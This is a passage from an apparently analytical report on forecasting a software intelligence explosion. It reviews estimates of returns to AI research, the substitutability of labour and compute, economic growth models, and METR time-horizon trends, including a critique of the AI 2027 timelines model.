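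More testing is also associated with faster progress in the data (p = 0.004). This could be partly because developers run more tests when they have promising ideas to try, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to separate that from the effect of testing itself.

For four other fields, they had only an average growth rate of efficiency, over 4 years in reinforcement learning and 10 to 21 years in the others, and they measured research effort by counting the authors who published on the topic. They used Bayesian inference, starting from a broad probability distribution for r with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. In computer vision, a single growth rate narrowed this interval to 0.82–2.42. Much of that precision comes from assuming that the standard equation holds, which one growth rate is not enough to test.

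Some of the growth rates are also rough. Erdil and colleagues estimated that software for Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) doubled in efficiency every two years. They inferred this from a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, together with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

The table lists the main estimates, including two from the research organisation Forethought that later parts of this section explain. Ranges are 90% intervals unless marked otherwise.

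| Field | Source | Research input | Method | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Bloom and colleagues | Spending divided by wages | Growth rates, λ = 1 | 0.32 | – |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Erdil and colleagues | Same | Maximum likelihood | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ > 0 |
| Chess, 2013–2024 | Erdil and colleagues | Tests per day | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
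| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability, 1997–2018 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Language models, from 2022 | Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI staff and compute | Growth rates | 0.96 | – |
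| AI software after full automation | Eth and Davidson | Mostly authors | Judgment from estimates above | – | 0.5–2, best guess |
| AI software after full automation | Davidson and Houlden | Authors | Judgment from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6, full range |

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats that estimate as weak evidence against an explosion and concludes that the existing data do not strongly support one. Chess programs differ a lot from language models, though, so a forecaster has to choose between good chess data and poor data from a field closer to language models.

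The choice of authors to count also matters. A narrow count of a young field starts near zero and so grows quickly, which makes r low. A broader count grows more slowly, which makes r higher. Eth and Davidson give an extreme example in which the median efficiency gain across algorithms of all kinds was 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. The resulting estimate of r is 4, which they advise readers to treat with a lot of caution.

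### How fast software improves

The other half of the ratio is the growth of software efficiency. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance and recording how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to many image recognition systems and estimated a doubling time of 9 months. This difference alone would change r by a factor of almost two.

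Estimates for other kinds of AI vary even more. Eth and Davidson list doubling times of 8 months for training language models (interval 5 to 14), 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. The price of running a language model of a given quality has halved every 3.6 months, but partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on 6 months.

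Estimates for language models rest on few observations, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Fitting a line to a handful of models can give absurd results, such as the 30,000-fold annual growth that Ho mentions. A statistical model avoids such outliers but needs stronger assumptions. An earlier paper by Ho assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given time, and Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

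Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance also misses new capabilities. ChatGPT was much more useful than the raw model underneath it, and no one can say how many doublings of efficiency the improvement equals. Eth and Davidson define a doubling as any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would, but applying this definition still requires guessing how many copies of the old model a smarter one is worth.

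Some of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires the larger model to exist already, so it reduces the compute needed to reproduce old capabilities without extending the best ones. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, which counts of staff and chips leave out.

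The size of a software improvement can also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), as described by Epoch AI, tested this by training LSTM language models and the Transformers that replaced them. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. The other innovations tested added very little.

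If this is right, much of the past growth in software efficiency came from using more compute on a few old ideas. A company with a fixed number of chips could not repeat that, however many AI researchers it had. The estimated growth rate is also lower, at 2.23-fold a year. With Ho and Whitfill's inputs, that gives an r of 0.94 when counting only staff and 0.70 when counting staff and compute, even before holding the number of chips fixed.

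Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP, so the 10^23 figure extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also left out gains from data and post-training. Ho points out that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does. He also agrees with Eth and Davidson that Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3-fold growth a year was too low, and correcting it would raise r. He considers the net effect on the chance of an explosion unclear.

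### Adjustments by judgment

None of the measured estimates describes a takeoff, where AI does the research, chips stay fixed and the easiest improvements are gone, so forecasters adjust them. Eth and Davidson start from the estimates for separate fields and allow up to a doubling for post-training and up to another doubling for new capabilities, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then halve this to 0.5–2 because chips would be fixed.

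Eth and Davidson argue for the halving but have not measured its size. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also be informative, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current model, they will need more compute as AI improves. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming that chips stay fixed and society does not slow progress.

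Davidson and Houlden set out their steps one at a time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starting from the computer vision estimate of 1.4:

1. **New capabilities double r to 2.8.** More efficient training allows a company to train a smarter model with the same compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2.
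2. **Post-training raises r to 4.** Fine-tuning and better prompting improve AI further, though the gains may run out if the underlying model stays the same.
3. **Fewer experiments lower r to 3.** Past researchers had more chips every year.
4. **Fixed hardware scale lowers r to 1.7.** Each increase in scale gave researchers new easy gains. To remove these, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's doubling time for image recognition to OpenAI's.
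5. **Approaching the limits lowers r to 1.2.** They assume that r falls in a straight line to zero over the next ten orders of magnitude of software progress, and that about three of these will have passed by 2030.

They then multiply and divide 1.2 by 3 to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1. Leaving out any single step, while keeping the same method for the range, changes the result as follows:

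| Step left out | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| New capabilities | 0.6 | 27% |
| Post-training | 0.84 | 42% |
| Fewer experiments | 1.6 | 71% |
| Fixed hardware scale | 2.1 | 84% |
| Approaching the limits | 1.7 | 74% |

The final estimate of 1.2 is close to the measured 1.4 only because large adjustments nearly cancel. The two upward adjustments alone would give 4, and the three downward adjustments alone would give 0.4.

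The fourth step is the most doubtful. OpenAI and Epoch AI estimated their doubling times with different methods and over different years, so the ratio between them may not measure the effect of hardware scale. The third and fourth steps, which together multiply r by 0.42, may also count some of the same effect twice. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and compute contribute equally to research. With OpenAI's growth rates for staff and compute, that assumption would by itself multiply a staff-only estimate by about 0.4. The total reduction is therefore reasonable if the two steps describe one effect, but too small if the loss of new hardware scales is a separate effect.

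Davidson and Houlden also check their answer by counting only improvements that let AI run on less compute, which avoids guessing the value of a smarter model. They reduce 1.4 to about 1, since training efficiency can grow up to twice as fast as running efficiency, and then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation. They consider this broadly consistent with 1.2, but the check leaves out the three downward steps. Applying those gives about 0.3 to 0.6, so on this measure the conclusion that r probably exceeds 1 depends on giving substantial credit for new capabilities.

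### The initial speed-up and the distance to the limits

To forecast how large a software intelligence explosion would be, a modeller also needs a starting speed and a point at which software stops improving. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then collect estimates of how much faster software would improve:

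- **Survey, overall question:** five AI researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 for all AI progress, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, this implies about 10 for software.
- **Survey, separate sources of speed-up:** the same method gave 28 when the researchers estimated each source, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, separately.
- **Slowdown with less compute:** researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, thought that having a tenth of the compute would make them 40% slower. The project calculated a speed-up of 21 from this.
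- **Economic model:** thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they get in each other's way. The product is 15.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8, which is lower than all four figures. They reasoned that earlier, weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements. Their model also requires an estimate of the current pace of software progress, for which they again rely on judgment. They shorten Epoch AI's doubling time of 8 or 9 months to 6 months to allow for post-training, then to 3 months to allow for smarter models. With a speed-up of 8, software would at first double about every 11 days.

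Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software improvement by comparing AI with a human. If training AI that can automate research takes 10^28 FLOP and a person learns with about 10^24, software could improve by 4 orders of magnitude before AI learned as efficiently as a person. They allow for 2 to 6. AI might also learn more efficiently than people, who see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on irrelevant subjects and have to communicate through slow language. Multiplied together, the low estimates for these factors give about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones 14, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they call a massive remaining uncertainty. They note that the largest gain Epoch AI had found over any period was about 2 orders of magnitude,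 in three years.

With these distributions, their simulations give a probability of about 60% that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about 20% that it compresses at least ten. They also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. Because that version starts earlier, they dropped the fifth adjustment and added three orders of magnitude to the distance. Dropping the adjustment raised the median r to 1.7. In this version, the probability of compressing at least ten years rose to 32%.

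Better measurement could replace some of these judgments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and recording how much they improve software, which would directly test how far progress depends on chips. They also suggest training models at different scales to see whether improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these experiments, which would require training runs as large as those of the best current models.

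## Estimating how well inputs substitute for one another

Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.32 for OpenAI with fixed chips depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption. As the AI workforce grows, the figure rises towards their full estimate of r, 0.96, if AI researchers can replace chips more easily than Cobb–Douglas implies. It falls towards zero if they can replace chips less easily.

### The CES equation and its ceiling

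Economists usually describe substitution with the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) equation. For AI research it reads

R = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is research effort, K is compute for experiments, and L is the labour of people and AI systems. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Modellers also express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, which means that the scarcer one limits output. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the equation turns into Cobb–Douglas, R = K^α · L^(1−α).

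Suppose K and L both start at 1, so R is also 1, and L then grows without limit while K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and R can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights this ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.5 it is 4, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most quadruple research effort. Under Cobb–Douglas, R has no ceiling. The table shows research effort at equal weights when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

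| ρ | σ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×100 | Labour ×1,000 | Labour ×100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 6.8 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of 67%, the share that Ho and Whitfill used, the ceiling at ρ = −0.15 drops from 102 to 14.

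A ceiling on research effort changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for each range of σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition holds, r greater than 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even with σ below 1, progress can be very fast for a while if the ceiling is high.

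### Labour and compute in AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Their main regressions use 27 company-year observations, although the periods they list contain only 25.

They infer σ from prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its mix of compute and staff according to what each costs. Under the CES equation this gives

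ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 2 will use about 20% more compute per employee, and one with σ = 0.5 will use about 5% more. The slope of the relationship is therefore the elasticity.

This baseline version gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies raised their compute per employee more than proportionally. On this evidence, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

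Whitfill and Wu then tried another definition of the compute input. Useful experiments may have to grow as the best models do, so they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages, but the companies had not moved their spending towards staff, as they would have if staff and experiments were good substitutes.

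They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row uses wages in each company's region to isolate changes in staff costs that are unrelated to the company's own productivity. Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar. But the raw-compute estimate of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, and corresponds to a ceiling of about 300 at equal weights. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1.

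The raw-compute version is doubtful because adding training compute as a control completely changed the estimate, which should not happen if the equation is right. The frontier version is doubtful because of its data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcounts changed. They acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. Actual research compute figures from a few companies would be more useful than another regression on this dataset.

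### Beyond the historical ratios

Before this study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. It argued that a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out early. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

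His objection to extrapolation is the most convincing part of the reply. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the first table, when labour doubles, research effort is 1.41 at ρ = 0 and 1.37 at ρ = −0.5, a 3% difference that noise in company data could easily hide. When labour grows 100,000-fold, the results for the same two values differ by a factor of about 80.

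Several of his other arguments suggest that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Economic data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. Eight AI researchers were surveyed, and their median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. AI can also improve in many ways, from better experimental design to better data, so developers can favour whichever one depends least on chips.

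Davidson also considers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. The falling number conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that it is constant. But continued progress doesn't show that frontier experiments are dispensable unless they were the scarce input during those years. If companies were short of good researchers instead, progress would have continued even if researchers and frontier experiments were perfect complements.

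He settles on a range for ρ of −0.2 to 0, mostly by working backwards from the maximum speed of progress. He finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally intelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. His estimate of ρ therefore restates his judgment about the maximum speed. No one has observed either quantity. Few AI researchers have intuitions about ρ, but they can at least discuss a maximum speed.

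Davidson argues that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table suggests that it matters sooner, since Cobb–Douglas gives three times as much research effort as ρ = −0.2 when labour has grown a thousandfold. Allowing for bottlenecks, Davidson puts the chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware at 10–40%.

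### The dispute over −0.15

The AIFM's developers chose a median ρ of −0.15 for labour and compute, with a plausible range that includes zero. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, used plain Cobb–Douglas and asked Eli Lifland why the AIFM did not. Kwa reports that Lifland answered that Cobb–Douglas implausibly implies infinitely fast progress if compute becomes infinite while the number of researchers stays fixed.

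Kwa replied that he does not find the implication so strange. He thinks researchers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times, and might then develop in months algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He also argued that the choice hardly affects his results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 in the period he models.

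Kwa's point about the ratio holds for timelines. At equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour gives 2.9 times the research effort at the AIFM's value of ρ = −0.15 and 3.2 times under Cobb–Douglas. At a hundredfold increase, the AIFM's value gives about a third less than Cobb–Douglas. But a takeoff forecast covers much larger changes. Under Davidson and Houlden's definition, full automation multiplies research labour by 900 on the first day. Cobb–Douglas then gives more than twice as much research effort as the AIFM's value, and the gap widens as software improves.

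The thought experiment Lifland and Kwa discussed also assumes unlimited compute and fixed labour, whereas a software intelligence explosion would involve rapidly growing labour and fixed compute. The CES equation uses the same ρ for both cases, and at equal weights the two ceilings are identical. A modeller who picks ρ to make the first ceiling plausible therefore also sets a limit on how much AI researchers can achieve without new chips, even though the argument about infinite compute gives no evidence for that limit.

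### Tasks as inputs

The CES equation also applies to tasks. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the benefit of automating the rest, just as scarce chips limit the benefit of extra researchers.

Tadepalli shows that if AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of AI research tasks and people move to the rest, research effort can rise by a factor of at most (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)). At f = 90%, Kwa's assumption that tasks cannot replace each other at all gives a factor of 10. The AIFM's value for coding tasks, ρ = −2, gives 32, and Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, borrowed from GATE, gives about 370. Yet Tadepalli finds that learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, because tasks are automated so quickly in the baseline that the condition that depends on σ would hold even if σ were zero. Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments, so this result does not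 settle the dispute over labour and compute.

*GATE*'s default economy-wide ρ of −0.65 is roughly the midpoint of the values implied by σ = 0.45 and σ = 0.87. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, draw on similar evidence but choose σ = 0.3 (ρ ≈ −2.3). They argue that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. Firms can respond to higher wages by handing whole tasks to machines, so capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another. If they are right, *GATE*'s default ρ is too high.

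They also point to the income paid to the owners of computers. The share of income going to them in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what we would expect if tasks are complements, because the economy then gains less and less from improving what is already abundant.

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of (1−s)^(1/ρ), with everything else held constant. This is the CES ceiling again, with 1−s as the weight of the fixed input. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output at σ = 0.3. Cognitive tasks that a remote worker could do might account for a third of GDP, and infinite productivity at all of them would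 add just under a fifth to output. With GATE's ρ the gain would be 87%, and under Cobb–Douglas it would be infinite.

### Jones and Tonetti's projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They had Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching and summarising literature, list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in different years. For American private business, they concluded that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

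These figures depend on both σ and the chatbot's judgments. At σ = 0.1 the lost growth falls to 57%, and at σ = 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen without new automation. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, the advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then built a model in which automation also speeds up the discovery of ideas, and ran it with two settings:

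- **AI continues past patterns.** Machines improve as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.
- **Everything improves like computers.** Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth is about 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

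These numbers come from version 0.4 of the paper (March 2026), which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary. In July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gave the fastest scenario's growth in 2040 as 13%, so it helps to state the version when quoting these numbers. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then because they think automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

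The strength of the feedback in the model, Φ, plays a part similar to r, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate it from data as

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1−σ)] / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is their assumption about how fast people improve, and 3% is current growth. With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, Φ is just below 1. It reaches 1 at a σ of about 0.32, and GATE's σ of 0.61 would give 1.6. A tiny change in σ therefore moves the past-patterns setting from steady growth in the long run to an explosion. That matters less for the next few decades than it sounds, since growth accelerates very slowly when Φ is near 1. Even the computer setting, with Φ of about 2, takes some 40 years to explode.

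### The case for explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth accept that tasks are complements. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) compares different values of ρ, assuming that full automation would raise world output 100-fold. If AI has taken over 90% of tasks and made each of them 100 times as productive, output rises about 20-fold at GATE's ρ but less than threefold at Jones and Tonetti's. In both cases most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, which removes the final bottlenecks. Jones (2026), writing as a sceptic in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

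Potlogea and Ho report that GATE projects growth above 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and above 30% once the share reaches 50–70%. Making ρ much more negative usually does not prevent a large acceleration. They conclude that bottlenecks between tasks are weaker than sceptics think. In GATE, though, investors can rapidly build more AI workers, and Potlogea and Ho reject the growth that its default run projects. Heavy investment can overcome a low ρ in the model, but this does not show that it would do so in practice.

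In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied research sectors that improve one another while rising output pays for further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as automation advanced fast enough.

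That proviso explains most of the disagreement. Jones and Tonetti's formula for Φ and Tadepalli's condition for AI research both divide the speed of automation by 1−σ, so moving σ from 0.3 to 0.61 has the same effect as making automation 1.8 times faster. Estimates of that speed differ by much more than a factor of 1.8. Jones and Tonetti's rate for private business is 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. In Tadepalli's baseline for AI research, software progress alone removes about two-thirds of the remaining tasks each year. That baseline is based on the increasing length of the coding and research tasks that AI completes in METR's tests. The two figures cover different kinds of work, and test tasks are tidier than real ones. Even so, a forecaster who wants to know whether weak links will hold back growth should spend more effort on estimating the speed of automation than on estimating σ.

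### When a value becomes a choice of equation

An error of 0.1 in most parameters changes a forecast a little, but the same error in ρ near zero can change the kind of forecast the model produces. Moving ρ from −0.5 to −0.4 raises the ceiling from 4 to about 6. Moving it from −0.1 to −0.05 raises the ceiling from about 1,000 to about a million, and at zero the ceiling disappears. Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is at the lower limit of σ, which is zero. There, CES has fixed proportions and extra labour adds nothing.

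A parameter's range can therefore implicitly rule out an equation. *GATE*'s range for ρ ends at −0.2 because Epoch AI wanted tasks always to be complements, so no user can choose Cobb–Douglas. Tadepalli took the upper limit for research tasks from GATE, so that range also excludes Cobb–Douglas. The AIFM's range for labour and compute includes zero, so its simulations can mix runs with a ceiling and runs without one. An average over such runs is nearly meaningless because a few draws near zero can outweigh all the others.

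Modellers can make the choice of equation explicit by assigning Cobb–Douglas and CES separate probabilities and reporting the results for each. They can also state the ceiling on the speed-up next to ρ, because readers can judge whether a hundredfold speed-up is plausible more easily than whether ρ = −0.15 is. Recording the largest ratio of labour to compute in each run also helps. If the ratio never rises more than tenfold, CES with ρ = −0.15 and Cobb–Douglas differ by about 10%, and the modeller can leave the choice open. If it rises a thousandfold, the modeller needs to justify the equation separately.

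## Tying the model to measured AI capabilities

The returns to research and the elasticity of substitution determine how fast effective compute grows once AI does much of the research. To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a modeller must also decide how much effective compute the milestone requires. The FTM based this requirement on the human brain. The AIFM instead takes a measure of present AI capability, called an anchor, extends its trend to a level that seems to match the Automated Coder (AC), and uses the effective compute at that point. Since August 2026 it has used three anchors: the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company.

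### From METR's tests to a compute requirement

The oldest of these anchors is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the AI takes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's tests the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

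METR starts by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the AI succeeds with probability p gives the formula in a technical note by METR (2026):

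horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h · (1/4)^(1/β). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so its β is about 0.8. The 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not an even chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

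METR then plots each AI's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time, which has been getting shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

The forecaster then has to choose the horizon that counts as the milestone. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and the AC needs one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. If it doubles every 4 months while effective compute grows 12-fold a year, each doubling corresponds to about 2.3 times as much effective compute, so the model requires about 4,000 times as much to reach the milestone. Because the AIFM ties the horizon to effective compute and not to the calendar, slower investment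 in chips delays the milestone.

The example assumed an exponential trend, on which every doubling takes the same amount of time. A forecaster can also choose a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's earlier timelines model, published with the *AI 2027* scenario, shows how much depends on that choice. Its milestone was the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding version of the AC. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They put about 40% probability on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic judged that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland chose 10 years.

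In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, took the model apart. The write-up gave no equation for the superexponential curve, so titotal derived one:

H(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

H0 is the starting horizon, T0 the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the one before. With α = 0.1 the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T0/α, which is 45 months after the start. That date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the horizon the milestone requires. The table shows the time to reach the milestone on each curve. It counts a work year as 2,000 hours and leaves out any speedup of research by AI.

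| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times lower delays the superexponential forecast by only eight months. When a Reddit user tried this change in the published code, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, as titotal acknowledged. But a forecaster who uses it mostly determines the date by choosing α and T0, and the measured horizon has little effect.

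The forecasters nevertheless gave α no uncertainty. They also set H0 at exactly 15 minutes in every simulation, despite the wide error bars on METR's graph. In the June update, Lifland added uncertainty for α.

Some of titotal's other objections concerned the gap between the write-up and the code:

- **The benchmark fit was missing.** The forecasters' preferred method began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks, to find when AI would match the best human. The code contained no such fit. Each forecaster entered a date by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80% interval.
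- **The public graph came from elsewhere.** The superexponential line that the group showed to readers, and later compared with new AI results, was not an output of the model. Its caption gave a 15% shortening per doubling, where the model used 10%.
- **The "exponential" case was not exponential.** The code added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve. Run backwards, the speed-up equation implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI assistance was 3–30%.

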